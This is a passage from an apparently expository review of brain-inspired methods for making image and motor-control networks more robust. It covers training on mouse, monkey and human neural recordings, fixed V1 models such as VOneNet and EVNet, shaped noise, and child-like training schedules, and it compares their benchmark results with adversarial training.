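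Li and colleagues then tried other targets for the similarities. They shuffled the mouse data, so that the similarities no longer belonged to the right pairs. They took similarities from the layer of VGG-19, an ordinary classifier, that earlier work had found most like V1. They also used the raw recordings, without the predictive network. Each of these helped with noisy pictures, but less than the cleaned-up mouse data did. The weaker result for raw recordings slightly complicates the case for brain-like models, because the target that worked best had first passed through an artificial network. The likely explanation, which Li and colleagues also give, is noise in the raw recordings.

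They also looked for the smallest change to a picture that would fool each classifier. The table gives the median size of this change over 1,000 pictures, measured as the largest change to any pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Training | Change needed to fool the classifier |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.0025 |
| Similarities from VGG-19 | 0.0028 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 |
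| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 |

The mouse data did best among the penalties, with an improvement of 0.0009, but shuffled data gave 0.0005. More than half the gain came from having a penalty of this general kind. Adversarial training was more than eight times as effective as the mouse data. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, so one level is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical attack on the mouse-trained classifier could succeed with changes smaller than one level, while an attack on the adversarially trained classifier needed changes of more than seven levels.

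Li and colleagues reply that adversarial training is designed to resist attacks whose size is measured this way and does much worse when other measures are used, whereas they did not design the mouse penalty to stop any attack. This is a fair defence of the method as a scientific result, but it is less help to someone choosing a classifier. They also say they do not know which aspect of the neural representation produces the benefit, and call this the most important question.

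### The same gain without the mouse

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found a large part of the answer. They treated each photograph as a list of pixel brightnesses, subtracted the average and calculated the cosine for each pair, as before. These pixel similarities had a correlation of 0.83 with the mouse similarities. This is not very surprising, because V1 neurons respond to simple features such as edges, so pictures with similar pixels should produce similar activity there.

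Attias and colleagues then replaced the mouse similarities in the penalty with the pixel similarities. This made the classifier more robust to random noise and to the Boundary Attack, which starts from a badly altered picture and moves it back towards the original for as long as the classifier still mislabels it. It did not make the classifier more robust to adversarial examples made for one classifier and reused on another. So the mouse similarities contained useful information that the pixel similarities lacked.

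One visible difference was that the mouse similarities covered a wider range. Attias and colleagues tried exaggerating the pixel similarities with a threshold, usually 0.8:

- if the pixel similarity is above 0.8, the target is 1
- if it is below −0.8, the target is −1
- otherwise the target is 0

In practice the values used were just inside 1 and −1, where arctanh is still finite. A classifier trained on these targets, with no access to brain data at any stage, matched the mouse-trained one on random noise, reused adversarial examples and the Boundary Attack. As few as 100 photographs gave a worthwhile gain, and they could come from the classifier's own training set.

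Both classifiers were also vulnerable to SimBA, an attack that makes small changes to a picture one at a time and keeps those that lower the classifier's confidence in the correct answer. Their scores against it were very close. Two methods could reach the same accuracy on noisy pictures for unrelated reasons, but a shared weakness makes that less likely.

The thresholded target trains an early layer to respond in the same way to near-duplicate images and in unrelated ways to all others. Adding noise to a picture produces a near-duplicate, so a classifier that has learned to ignore small differences will also ignore some of the noise. Attias and colleagues found that this training protected mainly against high-frequency changes, which look like fine speckle, rather than broad changes in light and shade. They cite earlier work that found that classifiers trained on neural data also rely on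 coarse structure.

Their method is no more competitive than the original. On heavily corrupted pictures, it did worse than three models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, as they had expected. The comparison with the mouse data is also limited because the threshold gave them an extra setting to adjust, which they recommend choosing by checking accuracy on distorted pictures. Even so, a few lines of arithmetic supplied as much information as the neural recordings, which were supposed to provide something engineers could not easily get elsewhere.

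Part of the brain-like argument still holds, because representations do affect generalisation. Li and colleagues made a network more robust by changing its representations while keeping its architecture and classification data the same. The other part of the argument is that the useful change is to make representations more like the brain's. The mouse results are now much weaker evidence for this than they seemed, because a rule that refers only to pixels produces the same improvement.

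The thresholded pixel target may be brain-like too, since V1 preserves much of the similarity between pixels. But defending the claim this way makes it much weaker, because plenty of things resemble V1 to that extent. The better defence is that Attias and colleagues found their rule by examining what the mouse data had contributed, and perhaps nobody would have tried it otherwise. Neuroscience would then be useful as a source of ideas that engineers can adopt without further recordings.

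The benefit may also depend on which brain area is copied. A pixel rule has the best chance of replacing recordings from V1. No such simple formula captures the similarity between objects that IT represents, because two photographs of a dog can have very different pixels. Experiments with later visual areas might therefore show a benefit that is harder to reproduce with a pixel rule.

### Recordings from monkeys and people

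Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, stayed with V1 but moved to macaques, whose vision is closer to ours. They recorded 458 neurons in two monkeys looking at 24,075 photographs. Their network, a VGG-19, had two jobs, which were to classify pictures and to predict the neurons' responses from one of its intermediate layers. As in the mouse experiment, a predictive model first learned the neurons' behaviour and then supplied cleaned-up responses, in this case for all 100,000 training pictures. The total penalty was

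L = L_class ÷ σ_c² + L_neural ÷ (2σ_n²) + log σ_c + log σ_n

Training adjusts σ_c and σ_n along with the network's weights, and so sets the balance between the two tasks. Without the logarithms, training could shrink the penalty towards zero by making both σ's very large.

Safarani and colleagues tested the network on 14 kinds of distortion that were absent from its training. It beat an ordinary VGG-19 on nine of them. It did better on noise, blur and digital artefacts such as those from image compression, but not on weather effects such as fog and snow. Shuffling the neural responses removed the benefit entirely. This is stronger evidence that the brain data itself helped than the mouse experiment gave, since shuffled data still helped there.

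Safarani and colleagues also built a comparison network, the Oracle, by training its lower layers on the distortions, freezing those layers and retraining the rest on clean pictures. The monkey-trained network often performed nearly as well. They limited the Oracle in this way to find out how much robustness the shared layers alone could provide, and they acknowledge that training every layer on distorted pictures should work better. But Geirhos and colleagues had found that such training helps mainly with the distortions it includes, and training on the monkey recordings did not require knowing the distortions in advance.

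Reliance on coarse structure does not seem to explain all of this. Safarani and colleagues reconstructed noisy pictures from the network's activity, limiting the total contrast so that it went to whatever the network was most sensitive to. They also filtered the original noisy pictures to have the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the reconstructions. The filtered pictures kept more background noise and had weaker edges. The network trained on monkey recordings also gave more weight to the parts of a scene that tend to catch the eye, though the researchers point out that this is only a correlation. They did not test a pixel-based target, which nobody had yet proposed for this purpose, so one might do as well here too.

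A group led by James DiCarlo at MIT then trained a network to recognise objects while making one of its layers respond as similarly as possible to monkey IT neurons (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, *When computer vision works more like a brain, it sees more like people do*, 2023). The training also made the layer respond more like neurons in another monkey, whose recordings were not used in training, even on new pictures. The network's successes and failures were more like people's, and it resisted adversarial examples better than a network of similar size without the neural training, though stronger attacks still fooled it.

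*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, includes a table of results for this experiment. The experiment used 188 IT neurons, 2,880 grey pictures and CORnet-S, the network with feedback loops. On adversarial versions of the kind of picture the monkeys had seen, accuracy rose by 13.3 to 20.9 per cent, depending on the attack. On everyday photographs from another collection it rose by 9.6 to 11.1 per cent, so about half to three-quarters of the gain carried over to new pictures. But some of the attacks were very weak. Two allowed changes of only 0.001 and 0.002 per pixel, well under one level of brightness in an ordinary image file.

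In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) used electroencephalography (EEG) recordings from people. EEG measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, which is much cheaper but much less precise than recording from inside a monkey's skull. They took existing recordings of ten people who had viewed 16,540 photographs, and trained ResNet-50 networks to classify the photographs and predict the signals from 17 electrodes at the back of the head. They trained 720 networks, one for each combination of 24 design variants, ten people and three random starting points.

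The best variant gained an average of 8, 4.4 and 7.6 percentage points against three kinds of adversarial attack. Variants that predicted the EEG better also tended to gain more robustness, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61. The signals that mattered most came about a tenth of a second after the picture appeared. But the variants differed in which layers fed the EEG prediction, so a good choice of layers might have improved prediction and robustness independently. When Guo and colleagues trained their best variant on shuffled EEG or random numbers, it still became more robust, though less so than with the real signals. They think this deserves separate study, since it means some of the benefit comes from the statistics of the signal and not from what the brain was responding to.

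### What a perfect teacher could add

Mineault and colleagues collect the results of these experiments, except the EEG one, in a table. The table also includes VOneNet, a network with a fixed model of V1 built into its first stage.

| Recordings | Test | Gain over an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse V1 (Li and colleagues) | Random noise, CIFAR-10 | 22.5% |
| Macaque V1 (Safarani and colleagues) | 14 distortions | 9.0% |
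| Macaque IT (DiCarlo's group) | Adversarial examples, familiar kind of picture | 13.3–20.9% |
| Macaque IT (DiCarlo's group) | Adversarial examples, everyday photographs | 9.6–11.1% |

The 22.5 per cent figure is for one noise level and is smaller than the gap of about 30 points that Li and colleagues describe at their highest noise level. The rows cannot be compared because the pictures, networks and attacks all differ.

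The last column shows the more serious problem. Mineault and colleagues object that most of these experiments compare brain-trained networks with ordinary ones, which have no defence at all, when the useful comparison is with networks trained to be robust. The criticism comes from supporters of this work, including Andreas Tolias, who co-wrote the roadmap and worked on both the mouse and the macaque V1 experiments.

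To see how much difference better recordings might make, they replaced the brain with a teacher network. The teacher was a small convolutional network, adversarially trained on a large set of artificial one-dimensional signals. Some student networks learned only from the teacher's answers, while others also had to match its similarity tables at three layers, just as the mouse-trained classifier had to match V1. Neither group was trained on altered signals.

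In the hardest condition, with the smallest training set, the students' accuracy under attack was:

| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 45% |
| Answers and matched representations | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 68% |
| Adversarial training and matched representations | up to 1 point more |

A network can become more robust by learning to match a robust network's representations, even when it trains only on clean examples. This gave 17 of the 23 points that adversarial training provided. Safarani and colleagues had found much the same with real pictures. The network they trained to match the Oracle's responses to clean photographs became nearly as robust as the Oracle.

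But this was close to the best possible case, because the experimenters knew that the teacher was robust to the attack, could record all its units without noise, and could have as many examples as they liked. Even so, adversarial training worked better, and adding the teacher's representations to it gained at most one point. By the roadmap's estimate, engineers could get the same gain by roughly doubling the computing power for adversarial training. Real recordings are also noisy, and when Mineault and colleagues repeated the simulation with CIFAR-10 pictures and added noise to the teacher's activity, the benefit shrank and then disappeared. A real brain may also be a less robust teacher than people assume, since *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) raises the possibility that IT neurons are no harder to fool than adversarially trained networks.

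Mineault and colleagues conclude that neural data has only a narrow path to directly making networks more robust. They put more hope in learning the principles behind the brain's representations and using them to design new methods. They also want experimenters to record how neurons respond to adversarial images, because all the neural data used for training so far came from clean ones.

### Motor cortex and robot actions

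Two papers from November 2026 apply the method to movement. In *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, Kapitonova and Ball (2026) trained networks to steer a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles towards a target. During training they rewarded each network for internal activity that correlated with recordings from the motor cortex of macaques making similar reaches. They paired each of two types of network with recordings from each of three monkeys, and trained every combination from 100 random starting points.

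On the targets used in training, matching the recordings cut the typical error by 12.9 to 72.5 per cent compared with training on the task alone. In eight directions absent from both the networks' training and the neural data, it cut the error by 13.4 to 66.0 per cent. Pairing the recordings with the wrong reaches gave far worse results, which is strong evidence that the recordings contained useful information about movement.

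Kapitonova and Ball also included the most important control here, a teacher made from the position and speed of the monkey's hand. Out of 18 comparisons, the neural teacher had the lowest error in ten and the hand-movement teacher in eight. When they pooled the results, the neural teacher was significantly better on trained targets and in new directions, but not on eight targets that they had withheld from the networks but kept in the neural data. With noise in the arm's sensory feedback, it was significantly better for one monkey out of three. Neural recordings may therefore provide a small benefit beyond what tracking the monkey's hand could supply. The mouse data provide less evidence of a benefit over the pixel rule.

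*Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (Jadhav, 2026) uses Moto, a system that learns from videos of robots. Moto describes the change between two video frames using a vocabulary of 128 codes, which a robot controller later uses to choose its movements. Jadhav trained the vocabulary twice from different random starting points. Both versions could reconstruct the videos well, but they grouped movements in almost unrelated ways. Ordinary training evidently does not determine the grouping, so the grouping is a natural place to add a bias.

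The bias came from recordings of one macaque's ventral premotor cortex, an area involved in planning hand movements, while the animal drew shapes. Jadhav added a penalty that made two shapes' representations in the vocabulary similar if the neurons responded to them similarly. The test measured how well similarities in the vocabulary correlated with those in the monkey's neural activity for five shapes left out of the penalty: a circle and an L in four orientations.

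| Vocabulary or measure | Correlation with premotor cortex on new shapes |
|---|---|
| Trained on premotor recordings | 0.52 |
| Trained on shuffled recordings | 0.41 |
| No added target | 0.20 to 0.26 |
| Trained on pen movement, shape descriptions or random targets | −0.17 to −0.03 |
| Direction in which the pen first moves, with no training | 0.65 |

The premotor recordings beat every other training target, but two of the controls weaken the result. The shuffled version scored almost as well, though the shuffling let some activity from the five test shapes into the training data, and it is unclear how much that leak raised its score. The starting direction of the pen, which can be read directly off the drawing, matched the monkey's neurons better than the vocabulary trained on them. The neural measurements ended a fifth of a second into each stroke, so they may have reflected little beyond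 its beginning. The starting-direction result closely resembles the pixel result for V1, which Jadhav cites as one reason for including controls of this kind.

The experiment used one monkey and one training run per target. Matching the neurons also raised the error in reconstructing robot video to 1.76 times the level without a target, and the vocabulary used only 44 of its 128 codes on test clips, compared with 126 in a version without a target. The scores for likeness to a brain do not measure how well a robot handles objects, and Jadhav had no results yet on whether the premotor vocabulary improves this. The paper specifies in advance that the robot must outperform both versions trained without an added target by more than those two differ from each other. It must also beat the version trained on pen movement to show that the neurons made the difference.

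## Building the anatomy of sensory cortex into a network

An engineer can build what neuroscientists know about a sensory area directly into a network's first layers, instead of training the network to match recordings. V1 is the obvious area to copy, because neuroscientists have studied and modelled its neurons since the 1960s. Building the layers by hand makes it easier to use ablation to find the cause of any gain, because each part represents a known kind of neuron or response.

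The best-known example is VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques, DiCarlo and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They first measured how well 30 trained classifiers predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons to 450 pictures of textures and noise, and how accurate each classifier remained under very weak adversarial attacks. Classifiers that predicted the neurons' responses better also resisted the attacks better, with a correlation of 0.85.

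The three classifiers closest to V1 had all gone through adversarial training, which uses no brain data, so robustness may cause likeness to V1 rather than result from it. Among the other 27 classifiers, the correlation between the two was still 0.73. To test whether likeness to V1 causes robustness, Dapello and colleagues built networks designed to resemble V1.

### A fixed model of V1

A VOneNet is an ordinary classifier with a model of V1 in place of its first block of layers. Training adjusts the later layers but never changes the V1 model.

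A picture first passes through a bank of 512 Gabor filters. Each filter is a small patch of light and dark stripes that fades out towards its edges, and it gives a large output wherever the picture contains an edge or stripes at the same angle. The filter's value at the point (x, y) is

G(x, y) = exp[−½ (u² ÷ σ_u² + v² ÷ σ_v²)] × cos(2πfu + φ) ÷ (2πσ_uσ_v)

where u = x cos θ + y sin θ is the distance across the stripes and v = y cos θ − x sin θ is the distance along them. The exponential makes the patch fade and the cosine makes the stripes.

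- θ is the angle of the stripes.
- f is their frequency, in cycles per degree of the visual field.
- φ is their phase, which decides whether a light stripe, a dark stripe or a boundary falls at the centre.
- σ_u and σ_v are the spread of the patch across and along the stripes.

The model treats a picture 224 pixels wide as covering 8 degrees, or 28 pixels per degree. A filter with f = 2 therefore has one light and one dark stripe every 14 pixels.

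Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' angles, frequencies and spreads at random from distributions that earlier researchers had measured in monkey V1, and drew the phases from a uniform distribution. The filters vary much more in size than those an ordinary classifier learns, and they occupy 25 by 25 pixels, compared with 7 by 7 in ResNet-50.

The model then turns the filter outputs into the responses of two types of V1 neuron. Simple cells keep positive outputs and replace negative ones with zero. Complex cells combine the outputs r₁ and r₂ of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart:

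complex response = √[(r₁² + r₂²) ÷ 2]

If a striped pattern moves slightly sideways, r₁ may fall, but r₂ rises to compensate. A complex cell therefore responds to stripes of the right angle and width regardless of their exact position, while a simple cell may stop responding when they move.

Finally, the model adds noise. When a monkey sees the same picture repeatedly, the number of pulses, or spikes, from a V1 neuron varies, and the variance is roughly equal to the average. The model imitates this with random noise whose variance equals the response r:

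noisy response = r + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance r

The relative size of the noise depends on the scale of r, so the model first scales its responses to match the average of recorded V1 neurons, 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds. At that level the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57, which is larger than the response. A response four times as strong has only twice as much noise. The noise stays on after training, when the network classifies pictures.

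### Attacks, corruptions and clean pictures

Dapello and colleagues compared a VOneNet built from ResNet-50 with the plain network and with two defences not based on V1. One was adversarial training, and the other was training on both pictures with specially chosen noise and the repainted photographs that reduce reliance on texture. The table shows the percentage of pictures each network classified correctly.

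| Network | Adversarial attacks | Common corruptions | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.4 | 38.8 | 75.6 |
| Adversarial training | 52.3 | 32.3 | 62.4 |
| Noisy and repainted pictures | 17.3 | 52.6 | 74.1 |
| VOneNet | 51.1 | 40.0 | 71.7 |

The V1 model tripled accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about four points. On corruptions, which include noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, it gained only 1.2 points. Dapello and colleagues report an overall gain of 18 points, but this figure averages the results for attacks and corruptions, and nearly all of it comes from the attacks. The review summary from NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, similarly called the network "marginally more robust" to image distortions.

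That small overall gain includes some losses. Compared with the plain network, accuracy rose from 47 to 63 per cent on coarsely pixelated pictures and by five to seven points on three kinds of noise, but it fell from 44 to 30 per cent on foggy pictures and from 39 to 29 per cent on low-contrast ones.

Each of the other defences was best at the problem it was designed for. VOneNet came first only when attacks and corruptions counted equally, with an average of 45.6 against 42.3 for adversarial training. But it needs no extra computing during training, whereas adversarial training needs a lot.

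VOneNet's tie with adversarial training also depended on weak attacks. The strongest per-pixel attack changed each pixel by at most one brightness level. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) tested a slightly modified VOneNet on stronger attacks. It classified 30.4 per cent of images correctly when the attack could change each pixel by one level, and 1.2 per cent when it could change each by four. Over 12 attacks of varying strength, VOneNet averaged 26.1 per cent, compared with 31.3 per cent for an adversarially trained network.

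Noise can also make a network look more robust than it is, because it makes it harder for the attacker to work out which way to change the picture. Dapello and colleagues allowed for this by averaging over ten samples of the noise at every step of the attack. Increasing this to 128 samples lowered accuracy at one brightness level only from 29 to 26 per cent, while plain ResNet-50 scored below 1 per cent, so the protection against weak attacks is probably real.

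### How much the noise contributes

To find out which parts of the V1 model mattered, Dapello and colleagues changed or removed them one at a time and retrained the network. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change to the V1 model | Attacks | Corruptions | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter settings spread evenly over the biological range | +0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
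| No fine-striped filters | −3.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |
| No coarse-striped filters | −1.6 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| No complex cells | −4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| No simple cells | −2.0 | −4.8 | −2.1 |
| No noise | −30.6 | +1.5 | +2.6 |

Without the noise, accuracy under attack drops to about 20.5 per cent, only four points above plain ResNet-50. When Dapello and colleagues added the noise to an ordinary ResNet-50 after the first block, scaled in the same way, they got less than half of VOneNet's total improvement. The filters and the noise evidently work better together. Much of the benefit comes from training with noise, since VOneNet kept over half its gain against attacks when they switched the noise off after training.

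These results make it harder to credit likeness to V1 for the gain in robustness. The versions with and without noise predicted V1 recordings about equally well, yet their accuracy under attack differed by 30 points. Using precise monkey measurements to set the filters also helped little, since filters with evenly spread settings did almost as well. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) argues the opposite, based on tests with smaller images. Both views could be right if the filters need to stay within the range found in V1 but not match its exact proportions.

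Simple smoothing explains some of the gain on noisy pictures. Removing the fine-striped filters made the front end a worse copy of V1 and less sensitive to fine detail, but raised accuracy on noisy pictures by about seven points. It also lowered accuracy on foggy pictures by a further nine or ten points.

VOneNet adds noise to each unit independently, but the variability of neighbouring cortical neurons is often correlated. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested whether correlations make noise more useful in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise items of clothing, altered the pictures (by blurring them, for example) and recorded how the activity of one layer changed. They added noise that varied most in the directions of those changes and retrained the later layers on clean pictures. For comparison, they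 used plain noise of the same average strength.

| Alteration | Shaped noise | Plain noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial attack | 33% | 4% | 0% |
| Random pixel noise | 82% | 62% | 59% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 30% | 28% |
| Elastic distortion | 77% | 79% | 79% |

Plain noise did not help with blur or rotation, so adding randomness is not a general fix for distribution shift. Noise shaped by a particular alteration helped a lot, but only after the experimenters had shown the network that alteration. Noise shaped by one natural alteration mostly gave little or no protection against another, much as Geirhos and colleagues had found when they trained networks directly on distorted pictures. Noise shaped by one adversarial attack, however, did protect against others.

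The older methods generally protected better against attacks. Against a medium-strength attack, accuracy was 74 per cent with adversarial training and 57 per cent with shaped noise. Adding plain noise to the input images also generally worked better than shaped noise against weak and medium attacks, though not against strong ones. Preble and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. They took the idea of shaped noise from studies of mouse V1 but calculated its shape from the artificial network, so the experiment tests a hypothesis about brains more than it tests a copy of a brain.

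### Adding the eye to the model

Other designers have copied different parts of early vision. In 2022 Evans, Malhotra and Bowers reported that biological filters improved robustness to noise and generalisation. Piper and colleagues cite this among several results showing gains from layers modelled on early visual neurons. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) added a model of pre-cortical visual processing to the front of a VOneNet without noise, using small images.

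Piper and colleagues extended this to full-sized ImageNet photographs with noise included. Their EVNet imitates the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay station between the eye and V1, and then passes the result to VOneNet's model of V1. It first adapts to the overall light level by replacing each pixel x with (x − m) ÷ m, where m is the picture's average brightness. Next it applies filters that respond to a small spot and subtract the light around it. At distance d from the centre, the filter's value is

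w(d) = exp(−d² ÷ r_c²) − k × exp(−d² ÷ r_s²)

where r_c is the radius of the centre, r_s the larger radius of the surround, and k the surround's relative strength. The model then divides each response by a measure of the contrast nearby, so that strong contrast does not swamp everything else, and adds noise. Piper and colleagues chose the settings by computer search to match six properties that earlier researchers had measured in neurons of the geniculate nucleus, such as the size of the centre.

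They also tried PRIME, a method not based on the brain that randomly alters training pictures while keeping the object recognisable. The scores here are lower than in 2020 because some of the attacks are stronger.

| Network | Attacks | Corruptions | New styles | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.3 | 39.1 | 33.3 | 75.4 |
| VOneNet | 26.1 | 40.4 | 37.1 | 72.9 |
| EVNet | 28.3 | 41.9 | 38.1 | 70.4 |
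| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 31.3 | 32.5 | 39.5 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-50 with PRIME | 14.3 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 76.0 |
| VOneNet with PRIME | 28.7 | 53.4 | 44.3 | 74.0 |
| EVNet with PRIME | 30.7 | 53.2 | 44.2 | 72.0 |

The eye model scored one or two points higher than VOneNet on each kind of altered picture but 2.5 points lower on clean ones. PRIME alone did far better than either brain-inspired network on corruptions and better on new styles, and it lost no accuracy on clean pictures. Adding the V1 model to PRIME barely changed the scores for corruptions and new styles but doubled accuracy under attack. The combination came within three points of adversarial training on attacks and was almost 12 points more accurate on clean pictures. This result is the best practical case for copying V1, at least where the attacks are weak.

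Copying the anatomy of sensory cortex does make a network's activity more like the brain's. In *Explaining V1 Properties with a Biologically Constrained Deep Learning Architecture*, Pogoncheff, Granley and Beyeler reached the highest overall V1 score on Brain-Score by building several features of early vision into ResNet-50. EVNet also matched the known properties of V1 neurons better than VOneNet, scoring 0.83 against 0.75.

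But EVNet's robustness did not come from the parts that produced this likeness. When Piper and colleagues removed parts of the network, the match with V1 weakened most without the contrast adjustment or the imitation M cells, which carry brightness but not colour, yet neither removal had any real effect on robustness. Removing the whole V1 model also barely changed overall robustness, and slightly improved accuracy on both corrupted and clean pictures. Four types of centre-and-surround filter, with noise, did about as well as the same filters followed by another 512 that were carefully modelled on V1.

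### New kinds of image

Recognising an object in an unfamiliar style is a different skill from resisting noise, and the evidence that EVNet improves it is weaker. EVNet's average accuracy on new styles was almost five percentage points higher than ResNet-50's, but more than half of that gain came from one collection of drawings, where accuracy rose from 20.9 to 33.9 per cent. Accuracy on cartoons rose from 51.2 to 57.1 per cent, while on a separate collection of sketches it fell slightly, from 23.3 to 22.7 per cent.

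EVNet also had a higher shape bias than ResNet-50, 49 per cent against 19. It is unclear whether this explains the gains on drawings, because an ablation that removed the imitation P cells, which carry colour, greatly increased shape bias but lowered accuracy on new styles by more than four points.

Jalil, Qazi and Iqbal (2025), in *NeuRN*, took on new kinds of image directly. NeuRN is a fixed first layer inspired by neurons in the visual cortex whose activity follows local contrast. It replaces each pixel with the standard deviation σ of the brightness values in a small square around it, divided by the largest such value in the picture:

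new pixel = σ ÷ largest σ

A flat patch becomes 0 whatever its brightness, and a sharp edge comes close to 1. A white digit on black and a black digit on white therefore give the classifier very similar inputs.

The NeuRN experiments covered 14 network designs, each trained on one collection of digits and tested on another. They used every pairing of four collections, which were handwritten digits (MNIST), the same sort of digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M), digits from scanned mail (USPS) and photographed house numbers (SVHN). NeuRN improved the accuracy of all 14 designs when they were trained on MNIST-M and tested on SVHN, and one rose from 25.6 to 69.0 per cent. It improved 11 of the 14 when they were trained on MNIST and tested on MNIST-M.

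The contrast filter often reduced accuracy when networks moved between the two plainer collections. When they were trained on handwritten digits and tested on scanned mail, eight of the 14 designs did worse with the filter, and DenseNet121 fell from 74.3 to 26.4 per cent. Discarding absolute brightness helps when the background changes, but may remove useful information when it doesn't. Some of the starting scores were at or below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so parts of the comparison provide little evidence about either method.

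Jalil and colleagues compared each network only with the same network without NeuRN, and they had not tested NeuRN on larger, more realistic images. NeuRN uses local standard deviation, an old image-processing tool that an engineer could have chosen without knowing any neuroscience. Its gains on new kinds of image are among the largest from any feature copied from biological vision, but they are for digits, and users need to know in advance which kind of change to expect.

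### Wiring sight to sound

These designs all copy how early visual neurons respond, but a network can also copy how brain areas connect. In the cortex, top-down feedback from later areas to earlier ones mostly strengthens or weakens existing activity. In *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026) built this kind of feedback into networks that receive pictures and sounds together.

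Each network had four visual areas, including V1 and IT, and three auditory ones. Forward connections drove activity in the next area. Feedback connections multiplied the activity they reached, so they could not activate a unit that had no forward input. The experimenters set each connection's direction using the layered structure of human cortex, where thicker upper layers suggest an area nearer the start of processing. In this brain-like network, visual areas sent forward signals to auditory areas and received feedback from them. A second network reversed these directions, and three more had directions chosen at random. All five had about 280,000 weights, which makes the other four unusually well-matched controls for the brain-like one.

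The networks learned to identify an ambiguous picture using a sound, or an ambiguous sound using a picture, and to ignore the second signal when it was misleading. The experimenters then paired an ambiguous sound with a picture of something else, so that no answer was clearly right. The brain-like network chose the picture 51 per cent of the time and the sound 33 per cent, while the reversed network chose the picture 16 per cent and the sound 78 per cent. People also tend to favour sight, so the human-derived wiring produced a more human-like preference.

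The preference sometimes improved accuracy. In a harder version, one network had to switch between all the tasks, and the feedback could also excite units slightly. The table from Tugsbayar and colleagues includes the most successful of the coin-toss networks.

| Task | Brain-like | Reversed | Best coin-toss network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous picture, helpful sound | 90.9% | 86.9% | 91.2% |
| Clear picture, misleading sound | 86.4% | 28.5% | 87.4% |
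| Ambiguous sound, helpful picture | 98.2% | 90.0% | 98.3% |
| Clear sound, misleading picture | 89.7% | 92.5% | 92.2% |

The reversed network did very badly at ignoring sounds. Tugsbayar and colleagues think this is because the sounds came from a smaller and easier dataset, which led some networks to rely on them too much. The brain-like network's bias towards vision protected it from that shortcut. On the last task, where the picture was the distraction, the brain-like network did worst of the three. A randomly wired network did as well as the brain-like one or slightly better on every task, so the human arrangement was one of several that worked.

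None of this shows better generalisation under distribution shift, because the networks were tested on new examples from the collections they had trained on. Only the conflicting pairs were a new kind of input, and they had no correct answer, so they could be used to measure preference but not accuracy. A preference for pictures is an inductive bias that could help with new inputs if pictures remained the more reliable signal, but it might make the network worse if the camera fogged up while the microphone still worked.

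## Training on a child's amount and order of experience

A child's experience includes relatively little language and begins with poor eyesight. Designers can train an ordinary network under similar conditions instead of copying the brain's wiring or activity. If the network learned as well as a child, the difference in experience would explain the gap in data efficiency, and closing that gap would not require a more brain-like architecture.

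### The size of the gap

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, use an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. By age 13 the total is:

13 × 2 million = 26 million words

13 × 7 million = 91 million words

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives an upper limit of 30 to 40 million words that a child hears by age three. Even at that rate, a 13-year-old would have heard fewer than 200 million.

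Developers train current language models on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026). For each trillion, the ratio to a child who has heard 100 million is:

1 trillion ÷ 100 million = 10,000

Developers usually count tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that four tokens make three English words, so a trillion tokens is still 7,500 times the child's total. A child who heard 7 million words a year would need more than 140,000 years to hear a trillion words.

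The comparison leaves out that children also see, touch and move things, and that people respond to what they say. Evolution had also shaped how they learn before they heard a word, although Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, point out that anything inherited has to fit in the genome. This favours inheriting a compact way of learning over a store of knowledge.

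A language model does more jobs than a child. It answers questions about law, chemistry and programming in many languages, and its developer can train it once and then run as many copies as people want. A network with a single job may need far less data. For example, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a brain-inspired network, learns a type of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. The ratio of 10,000 is therefore a poor measure of how much worse the architecture is, but it is large enough to be interesting despite these differences.

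### Starting with poor eyesight

A newborn's eyesight is about 20/600, meaning it sees at 20 feet what an adult with normal sight can see at 600. Newborns also detect contrast and colour poorly. Some researchers think this is useful, because a learner who can't see fine detail has to rely on the overall shape of things. As evidence they cite children born with cataracts, some of whom have lasting trouble recognising how parts fit together even after surgery. But these children also missed months of useful sight, so their difficulties may have another cause.

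Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training schedule in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They collected measurements of eyesight from birth to age 25 and used them to make a network's training pictures clearer as training went on.

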